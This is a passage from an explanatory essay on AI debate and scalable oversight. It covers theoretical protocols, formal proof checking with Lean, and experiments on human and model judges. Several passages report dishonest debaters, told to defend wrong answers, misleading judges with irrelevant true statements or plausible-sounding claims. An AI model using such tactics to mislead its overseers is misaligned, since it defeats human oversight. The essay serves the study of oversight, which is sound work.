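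An honest Alice also needs the split into sub-claims to be stable. Suppose the probability of answering each sub-claim wrongly is at most ε, however the errors are related. The split is ρ-stable if the probability that the overall answer is wrong is then at most ρε. A claim that needs all of 1,000 sub-claims to be true has a ρ of 1,000, because each sub-claim can have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false while the whole claim is certain to be false.

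Without stability, Bob can score better by denying a true claim. Suppose that *N* is prime, and that Alice knows it but can argue only by splitting the intervals into ten parts, three times over. Bob claims that a factor exists and spreads his doubt evenly across the parts, so by the last round his estimate is wrong by only 1 in 1,000. The amount at stake grows by a factor of ρ each round. If the developer has set ρ to 4, 1/256 of a point is at stake on Bob's first estimate and a full point on his last. By denying that *N* is prime, he saves 1/256 of a point on the first estimate and loses only 1/1,000 on the last.

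The protocol therefore rejects a true claim if every argument Alice can find for it is unstable, though one stable argument is enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such rejections unavoidable, because the protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when both come with unstable arguments. The protocol errs on the side of safety, since Bob can still defeat a false claim when the argument for it is unstable. For mathematics, where a proof fails if any step fails, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check, and keeping debate for claims based on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

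Stability was hard to define correctly. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits the error in each sub-claim taken by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, then joined as authors. They later developed a simpler protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen.

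### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors in single sub-claims, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and they continue with that one.

Li and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose study relies on a statistical assumption. Suppose the hospital manager would accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. There is then one sub-claim for each paper, which is that the paper is correct and supports the assumption.

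If Alice says that two thirds of the papers do so, she is claiming 66. For the assumption to lack a majority, the true number must be 49 or fewer, so at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false. Even with no idea which claims are false, Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of hitting a false one if he picks one of the 66 at random. After ten independent picks, he has about a 94% chance of finding at least one.

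If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false claim would reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new rules, he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses even if all 50 papers are sound.

The prime example ends the same way. Alice's conclusion depends on every one of the 1,000 assertions, so Bob can make his objection without looking for the factor.

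### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a quantity from the theory of computation. A sensitive block is any set of Alice's answers to her sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if every answer in the set changed. In the two-thirds example, any 17 of the 66 yes answers form a sensitive block, while in the prime example each answer is a sensitive block by itself.

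Now give each answer *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible total:

ρ = min Σ*tᵢ*, where Σ*tᵢ* ≥ 1 over every sensitive block.

For the 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 on each yes answer is enough, so the total weight is 66/17, or about 4. For 50 of 99 papers, each yes answer needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50. For the prime argument, the total is 1,000. This total is the same ρ as in the stability condition, so the two protocols handle the same class of problems.

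Bob also uses the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers must form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

Alice then has to defend that wrong answer with a new split, and the same reasoning applies. After *d* levels, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^*d* chance of reaching a false leaf claim, which the judge then checks. With three levels of splits like the two-thirds example, the chance is 1 in 4³ = 64, although the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. About 190 repetitions of the debate, each with one question for the judge, give Bob a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once. If every split were as sensitive as the 50-paper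 claim, he would need about 375,000 repetitions.

The developer decides how much sensitivity to allow. An argument in which five sub-claims must all be true has a ρ of 5. Three levels of such splits give 5³ = 125, which is no better than checking every leaf but may still be feasible. A higher limit lets Alice make more kinds of argument but requires more repetitions.

Li and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee. Bob's method works against any lie on any single question, whereas the proof for prover-estimator debate covers only his average result over many questions. But both proofs assume that the judge answers the leaf claims correctly.

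The readmissions study shows what a sensitivity limit would mean in practice. Its conclusion depends on complete records, comparable patients and correct code, and leaving out the patients who quit was enough to invalidate it. A sound study with twelve such requirements would have a ρ of 12, and Alice would lose if the limit were 4. She could try to lower ρ with independent evidence, such as results from other hospitals, so that no one mistake would matter so much. Li and colleagues think a judge should be suspicious of any argument that relies on imprecise human judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong. This seems reasonable for a survey of the literature, but it is harder to apply for a manager who has only one study. The proofs don't establish how many important claims have robust arguments, which is an empirical question.

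### Why black-box judgement sets a limit

Better rules of the same kind cannot make the search much shorter. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the work every such protocol needs, and their own protocol comes within modest factors of it.

The result holds even if Bob is honest and works with the judge. The two can see the entire tree of sub-claims and question Alice as much as they like, but they can learn for certain whether a leaf claim is true only by getting a human judgement on it. Suppose the tree has *d* levels, every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and no two leaves ask the same question. However Bob and the judge choose *m* leaves, another possible set of human judgements reverses the final answer while differing mostly on leaves they were unlikely to choose. Their chance of accepting Alice's claim differs between the two cases by at most *m*/ρ^*d*.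 To be right 95% of the time in both cases, they need *m* to be at least 0.9ρ^*d*, which is 58 judgements when ρ = 4 and the tree has three levels.

In the 50-paper claim, for example, even if Bob and the judge have checked 40 of the papers and found them sound, any of the other ten could still be bad and reverse the majority. Alice can't help, because she would say the same thing whether or not one of those ten was bad.

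The count includes both the judgements that Bob predicts and those that a person makes. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the number a person has to make to one, but the debaters would still have to work through the whole tree, which has 970,299 leaves in the example.

The proof treats human judgement as a black box that takes a question and returns an answer without revealing how it got there. Li and colleagues point out that all earlier theoretical work on debate does the same, and they conclude that solving a broader class of problems will require some further assumption about human judgement. Such assumptions can help a great deal in computer science. When a checker can read the code of the program it is checking, an untrusted party can convince it of the answer to any problem in PSPACE without an opponent. Li and colleagues doubt that this method would work for people, since it would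 require something like reading the code of human judgement.

Weaker assumptions may be enough. Li and colleagues note that one result in *How to Avoid Debate*, the 2026 work on proofs with a single prover, assumes that human judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Their lower bound doesn't cover that case. Whether people's judgements follow such a pattern is a separate question.

The bound also concerns the worst case, in which the error could be anywhere. A Bob who has seen thousands of flawed studies may have a good idea where mistakes usually occur. He wouldn't need to justify his hunch to the judge, because he only has to choose the next sub-claim. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. In the physics debates, though, the experts could tell from experience that an argument was wrong, but not where the error was.

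### Debate without a full decomposition

Demski's essay defends debate by assuming that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation of why it is bad that a person would accept. He believes this because he finds it hard to see what it would mean for an argument to be bad if nobody could ever explain what was wrong with it. A defeater can itself be a bad argument, in which case it has a defeater too. This defense doesn't assume that every correct answer has a tree of checkable sub-claims.

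In his version of the game, a person asks what to do with $100 she has found. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that she may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and proposes doughnuts for her colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that her colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The other concedes. After each turn, the person judges the new statement on its merits, assuming nobody will refute it later. She doesn't need to trust the theory of the game or reason about what an unchallenged claim implies.

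A system gains 1 point when it appears to defeat the previous statement, and loses 2 when the other system appears to defeat its reply. If *r* is the chance that the opponent will refute a false reply, making that reply earns 1 − 2*r* points on average. This is negative once *r* is above one half, so a beaten system then does better to concede. With a penalty of 1 point, the average would be 1 − *r*, which is never negative, and a beaten system would keep arguing because the debate might end before anyone answered it.

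Shah objected that this fails if honest arguments also have convincing but false rebuttals. If every statement has a convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can reward honesty alone. The larger penalty can even protect a liar. If the first system lies, the second may concede even though it could refute the lie, because a further lie in reply would cost it 2 points.

Demski conceded that his scoring rule helps only under odd assumptions, and that debate looks doomed under those assumptions anyway. Shah gave up his claim that Demski's assumption implies the weak version of factored cognition, so the essay may still offer a separate argument for debate. That argument would support a weaker conclusion than the PSPACE argument, in which each extra round lets the judge settle harder questions. Demski expects extra rounds mainly to correct the judge's mistakes about the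 opening statements, so the questions she can settle stay closer to NP, the problems whose solutions she could check herself.

Even under Demski's assumption, Bob still has part of his old difficulty with *N*. He can offer a true defeater without saying which interval is wrong, because the quick test shows that *N* has factors. Alice replies that the proof behind the test must contain an error somewhere. That reply is false, so by assumption it has a defeater too, but Bob still has to find one that this judge will accept. Demski still hopes that true defeaters are easier to find than false ones, so that training would favour honesty even if a sufficiently clever liar could always think of something to say.

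## Whether an argument's form can be judged without its content

In her last reply in the prime debate, Alice claimed that the proof behind Bob's quick test must contain an error. This claim is much less convincing if a computer has checked the proof. Mathematicians have written out the theorem behind the test in a formal language, and a program has confirmed every step, which doesn't require understanding what a prime number is. Irving and colleagues hoped that the judge of the thousand-page proof could similarly follow an inference about functors without knowing what a functor is. But she has to work in ordinary language and decide for herself whether the step follows.

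### A checker that knows no mathematics

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, is one such program. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains that these tools use a correspondence between logic and computing. A proposition is like a program's specification, and a proof is like a program that meets it.

On paper, someone might prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2*k* and 2*m* and their sum as 2(*k* + *m*). In Lean, she also has to define "even" and give the rule that allows her to factor out the 2. Lean then checks each line against a fixed set of rules. It would still accept the proof if she had written "frelk" instead of "even" throughout.

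Formal checking helps most when a proof is too long for people to check. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof. Hales turned to formal checking, and his team finished a machine-checked version in 2014.

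An overseer who receives a Lean proof doesn't have to trust the AI system that wrote it or have an opponent search it for errors, but she does have to know what it proves. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so Lean will accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative. Every step of that proof is sound, but a reader who doesn't know this convention will come away believing something false unless she notices that 3 − 5 should be −2. In a field she had never studied, she wouldn't know enough to notice such a discrepancy.

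When a proof is formally checked, the overseer only has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it relies on. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs and 249 pages of accompanying text, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can skip most of those pages, but she needs to know enough mathematics to read the formal statements.

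### The manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI followed this with a much larger release on 6 October, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation that posed roughly 4,000 problems to an internal model. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

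A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derived papers used. A wrong sign is an error of form, and Lean would reject a step that depended on it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about those without a Lean proof, which are more than half.

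Those results need readers who know the subject, and such readers are scarce. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

The results with Lean proofs also need knowledgeable readers, though for the shorter task of checking that the formal statements match the original problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that they did.

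Even a formal proof of the right statement does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty argument for a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a sound proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw only that the code had passed could conclude that her own argument was right.

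Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function by using four extra derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. They claim that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be right, but not that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

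If the overseer only needs to know whether a theorem is true, a Lean proof of the correct statement is enough. If other researchers plan to build on the paper's lemmas, somebody has to check that they match the ones Lean accepted. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation into Lean in all cases. A program could still translate correctly most of the time.

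### What ordinary arguments add

Few arguments outside mathematics come with definitions that a machine could use. Suppose the AI system tells the hospital manager that readmissions fell after the home visits began, that nothing else changed, and that the visits therefore cut readmissions. To judge the form alone, she could replace the subject matter with letters: *P* fell after *Q* began, and nothing else changed, so *Q* lowered *P*.

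The argument looks sound when written with letters because *P* stands for a vague term that can refer to two different counts. The first premise may count patients who returned to this hospital, while the conclusion is about patients who returned to any hospital. If some patients now go to a clinic across town, the premise can be true and the conclusion false.

The argument also relies on the unstated premise that the hospital recorded readmissions the same way before and after the visits began. Someone who knows how hospitals keep records might ask about this, but a person who sees only *P* and *Q* has no reason to.

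Valid deductions are safe to judge by form because their conclusions still follow after someone adds more premises. Most everyday reasoning isn't like this. For example, if most patients who received visits stayed out of hospital for a year, and Mr Hall received visits, it is reasonable to conclude that he will probably stay out too, until someone mentions that he has kidney failure. The first two statements are still true, but they no longer support the conclusion. To accept such an argument, the manager has to believe that nobody has left out a fact like this.

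Debate has an advantage over a single report because an opponent can supply the missing fact, but the manager then has to decide whether that fact is relevant. She can guess that kidney failure matters. If the opponent had mentioned a low serum albumin level instead, she would need a doctor to tell her that it is often a sign of poor health. The argument's form would not help her, because "Mr Hall has a low serum albumin level" fits into the argument in the same way as "Mr Hall has a blue front door".

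Weighing evidence raises the same problem, but the answer is a matter of degree. If a regression favours the programme and a survey of nurses goes against it, the manager has to decide how much weight to give each. Statisticians have rules for combining evidence, but to apply them she needs numbers, such as how likely nurses would be to complain about a programme that works. She can get those numbers only from knowledge of nurses and hospitals, or from a debater who is trying to win.

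In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Saunders and colleagues tested how well people judge the steps of ordinary arguments when each judge sees only one step. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The proof checker Lean, by contrast, returns the same result for the same step every time. People who see a step in isolation have to guess what its terms mean and which background facts they may assume.

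### Debates about worlds that do not exist

Inventing the relevant facts is one way to make sure that a judge doesn't know them. In 2026, a researcher had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, with their states, political systems and histories. The researcher then generated 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy relative to its rival's. A correct answer required combining several facts from the description.

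Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with about 70 billion parameters, read the description and each argued for one of the two answers over three rounds. The judge read the debate but not the description. In some debates the judge was another copy of the same model, and in others it was a weaker model with 8 billion parameters. The models debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates.

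In further conditions, the judge could check one, two or five facts by asking another copy of the 70B model, which had the description, whether the text supported a particular assertion. The model replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Facts the judge could check | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
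| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The stronger judge chose the wrong side in only 6 of 318 debates when it had no facts, and in 30 when it could check two. It made no mistakes in a smaller run of 39 debates with up to twenty checks, but a judge with a true error rate of 7% would also make none in 39 debates about one time in seventeen.

The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them, and found two main causes. The first, which accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's reversals, was that the judge picked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and the fact-checker rejected it. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether it was disputed, so the right reply was "not addressed". The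 fact-checker replied "no", and the honest debater lost credibility over a detail.

The second cause accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's reversals. The judge checked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, received a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest side had the better argument. In the debate about the blockade, for example, the dishonest side argued that the country had lost its supply of tin. Confirming this would not settle whether the country ended up weaker, because the loss had also pushed it into producing iron, and it soon made more iron than it had ever made bronze.

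The first problem comes largely from a poor fact-checker, and better instructions might fix it. The second is a failure to judge relevance, the same difficulty the manager has with the albumin level. The 70B judge made this mistake less often, which suggests it becomes rarer as judges improve.

The 1.9% result is weaker evidence than it first appears that a judge can choose the right side while knowing nothing about the subject, because the experiment had no reported condition in which the judge saw the two answers without a debate. In the published example, the correct answer includes a date and a 60% loss of toll revenue, while the wrong answer has no figures. If this was typical, a judge could have done well by choosing the more specific answer, and the debate might have added little or even made the judge less accurate.

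The judges also knew more than the design suggests. They had never heard of the countries, but they knew what a blockade is and why a country might want its own iron. Because the experiment hid facts but not concepts, it resembles the hidden-story experiments of Michael and colleagues more than the dispute about functors. An experimenter could test whether form alone is enough by replacing every meaningful noun and verb in the transcripts with an invented word and checking whether the judges still chose correctly.

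The result has other limitations. The 70B judge was as capable as the debaters, so there was no capability gap. The 8B judge was weaker in every respect, so its mistakes may come from its low general ability rather than from the gap between it and the debaters. It also ran out of room for text when it tried to ask many questions. The dishonest debater was told to argue for the wrong answer but had no training in how to win.

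### Believable conclusions and invalid arguments

The 8B judge treated a true statement as if it were a good argument. People make a related mistake, which psychologists call belief bias. In *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. One of the arguments was:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
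- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world, both premises could be true and the conclusion would be false. Another argument had premises of the same form: no nutritional things are inexpensive, and some vitamin tablets are inexpensive. Its conclusion, that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional, does follow, although many people would doubt it.

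Across the experiments, people accepted these shares of the arguments:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones in both columns, so logic did affect their answers. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Their opinions about cigarettes and vitamins influenced them even though each argument was only three short sentences long and the task was to judge form alone.

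Someone who wants to know whether a conclusion is true is right to consider how plausible it was beforehand. Doing so becomes a fault when a protocol requires the judge to assess only whether a step follows, as in the dispute about functors, and combines her answer with others on the assumption that she has done that.

Invented words probably do protect the judge, since she has no beliefs about them that could interfere. But when the subject is real and merely unfamiliar to her, as functors are, debaters who want to persuade her will compare it with things she knows. A dishonest debater can choose comparisons that make the false conclusion sound natural, as the inventor of the electricity box did when he pointed to the sun.

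Language models show a similar effect. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave several models the kinds of logic problems psychologists give people. The models reasoned better when the logical answer was also believable. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), Valentino, Kim and colleagues also found that models confuse plausibility with validity, and reduced the effect by altering the models' internal activations. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than those tested and may make this mistake less often on short syllogisms. A model that replaces a human judge could favour the same believable conclusions as the human.

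### Checks with a known chance of failing

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a way to rely less on the judge's impression of an argument. A person questions one model about one fixed claim, and a question counts as evidence only if it has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers.

The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. Before the conversation begins, the organiser writes a complete list of requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round she does the following:

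1. She draws one requirement at random.
2. She asks the model for the relevant entries and a comparison of the times.
3. She compares the entries with the original records.
4. If they don't match, or the schedule breaks the requirement, she rejects the claim.

Suppose a speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser draws the requirement that these two sessions must not overlap, the schedule fails whatever the model answers. With *J* requirements on the list, a schedule with a conflict therefore has at most a 1 − 1/*J* chance of passing a single check.

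The organiser can make mistakes too. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every mistake she makes lets the claim through, so a false claim passes with a probability of at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

She starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1/*q̄* after each passed check, and sets it to zero after a failed one. If she wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, she accepts once the score reaches 20. A false claim passes each check with a probability of at most *q̄*, so its score cannot grow on average. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything she has asked.

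Random checks are a poor way to find a single conflict in a list of 100 requirements. If she has a 90% chance of carrying out each check correctly, *q̄* is 0.991, and she needs 332 passed checks. If her slips were independent, she could instead go through the whole list twice, in 200 checks, and miss the conflict only 1% of the time.

Checks work much better when each one tests the whole claim. Suppose a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and claims that the product is *C*. The reviewer picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones. She multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. For tables with 100 rows and 100 columns, each check takes at most 30,000 multiplications, while multiplying the tables the usual way takes a million. Five passed checks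 give a score of 32 if she makes no mistakes.

She doesn't have to know what the numbers measure, so this is another case, besides Lean, in which a judge can reliably assess form without content. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives figures for a reviewer who makes mistakes. Five checks keep her chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with up to 6.2% if she spends the same effort multiplying the tables once herself. These figures assume rates of human error that nobody has measured.

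More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, because one slip by the reviewer or one bad answer from the model ends the review. With five checks, the calculation guarantees that she will accept a correct product about 91% of the time. For a correct schedule, which takes 332 checks, the guaranteed rate is close to zero.

The reviewer can still ask whatever she likes in between. Requests for clarification don't raise the score, but they may show her where to look. She can also follow up on suspicious answers if she fixes in advance the chance that each round is a random check. If that chance is one half, passing a round adds about half as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as passing one that was certain to be a random check.

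The method requires the hospital manager to have a claim that is either true or false, records she has reason to trust, and a procedure she can carry out. The limit on her own mistakes must hold even if the model gives accurate answers in the most confusing way it can. She also needs a complete list of what could be wrong. She could list requirements for a sound study and check them at random, but if she didn't know that patients who quit belong in the analysis, her list would omit that requirement. The study could then leave those patients out and still pass every check, however many she made.

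People have not yet tried the protocol. Its developers report simulations in which one language model questions another about its answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. The questioning model did not carry out prescribed checks, so the simulations don't test the theorem, but they do show what happens when one model probes another's argument on questions of different difficulty.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only cases where Sonnet never changed its answer. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend an answer it knew to be wrong, Haiku accepted 6% of them. When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9%, a difference that could be due to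 chance.

On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the same pair did far worse. Haiku accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones. According to the paper, Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5 on the same questions, accepted 73% of the correct first answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

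## What experiments show about judges who watch experts argue

When Haiku questioned Sonnet about problems from Humanity's Last Exam, it had no second expert to tell it which of Sonnet's claims to doubt. A debate provides one. Since 2022, researchers have measured how much this helps by comparing judges' verdicts with known answers. The debaters were either people or AI models not trained on the verdicts. The results conflict, partly because some judges hadn't seen a text that the debaters had read, while others had all the material but didn't know enough to assess it.

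### Judges who have not read the story

Parrish and colleagues ran the first trials, in which people debated questions about the long stories in QuALITY and other people judged. Debate did not help the judges answer the questions in the first paper, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), or in a second paper that used two turns.

Kenton and colleagues describe two later studies. In the first, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In the second, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong AI models helped both people and weaker models reach the right answer, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

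The only parts of the story that the judge saw in these later studies were short verified quotations. These gave her facts that she didn't have to take on trust. For example, a debater who claims that the captain sabotaged his own ship can quote the line in which the captain cuts the fuel pipe.

Part of the gain therefore came from the quotations. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a judge that could not see the article did better with debate than without it, but no better than a judge that could read the article. We would expect this if debate mainly passed on parts of the text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate's advantage also shrank in earlier work when the judge could see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking it better.

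Quotations can't fully explain why judges did better with debates than with consultants, because consultants could quote too. But a consultant picks only lines that support one answer, which was wrong half the time in these studies, while a debate gives the judge quotations chosen by both sides. A trial in which judges read both sides' quotations without their arguments would show how much the arguing adds. The difference may not matter to the hospital manager if her files contain a decisive line, such as the one listing 400 enrolled patients, but she needs more than quotations if the dispute is about what the numbers mean.

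### Judges who can read everything

Kenton and colleagues used nine sets of 128 questions, and in most of them the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on every set. But on the sets where the judge saw everything, a judge somewhat weaker than the debaters did little or no better after a debate than when it answered alone. More turns, worked examples and written reasoning before the verdict made little difference.

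The results were more favourable to debate when the AI system could choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judge was as likely to believe a consultant who had chosen the wrong answer as one who had chosen the right one. A manager in this position would approve right and wrong answers at the same rate (*a* equals *b*), so training on her approval would not favour correct answers. Compared with open consultancy, the judge in open debate did slightly worse when the first debater had chosen the right answer and much better when it had chosen the wrong one.

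Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, though the effect was smaller than in earlier work. They suspect that their model judges were at a disadvantage, because developers train models mostly to answer questions directly and judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task. They therefore recommend trying human judges.

### People judging science they do not know

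Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and AI judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and mirror-image biological molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers recruited the human judges online and told them not to look anything up. Each person chose the statement they thought was true, read one debate and chose again.

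One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable. The honest debater cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and a 1973 ban prompted by sonic booms. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A person who remembers Concorde can settle this without expertise in aviation policy.

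Of the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, 38 (41.3%) were right before and 53 (57.6%) were right after. Nineteen switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Consultancy changed more people's answers but did not improve accuracy. Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger increase than after debate.

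This experiment had no verified quotations, so people can gain from debate without them. They may have gained because a claim such as the one about Concorde matched something they half remembered, or because the opponent's reply was weak.

The debate group's improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but it compares people with their own earlier answers. They started below the 50% expected from tossing a coin because the researchers had made the false statements plausible and had balanced the sample so that about half the people held a false general belief about the technology. The final score of 57.6% is 53 correct answers out of 92, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The final scores for debate and consultancy, 57.6% and 48.8%, are also close enough for chance to explain the difference in groups of this size. The changes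 within each group differ more clearly, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more to correct.

People who started with a false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still worse than guessing. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. Their accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as in the first group, but not significantly better than chance.

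### Three votes instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tried combining judges' votes. They put 216 people who had read debates in three of their experiments into 72 artificial groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but never discussed it as a group. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

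A simple calculation explains why voting makes debate look better. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three judges vote independently, the majority is right 38% of the time when each judge is right 42% of the time, and 62% of the time when each is right 58% of the time. Voting turns a 16-point rise in accuracy into a 24-point rise, because it amplifies whichever way the judges already lean. It can't help if the debate leaves most judges wrong, or if they all make the same mistake.

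Judges' confidence also gave some indication of whether they were right. Among people who had read a debate, verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time. Only about a quarter of verdicts were that confident, so a developer who kept only those would have to pay for about four verdicts for every one it kept. The benefit of weighting votes by confidence is less certain, since it raised the number of correct groups only from 45 to 47.

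Discussing a debate in groups did not make judges more accurate. After three to ten minutes of discussion, individual accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If the hospital has three managers, these results suggest they should read the debate separately and vote. However, the groups were small and artificial, and Carro and colleagues call their findings on groups preliminary.

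### Judges who already know the answer

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. The table shows the percentage of correct choices by models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
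| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

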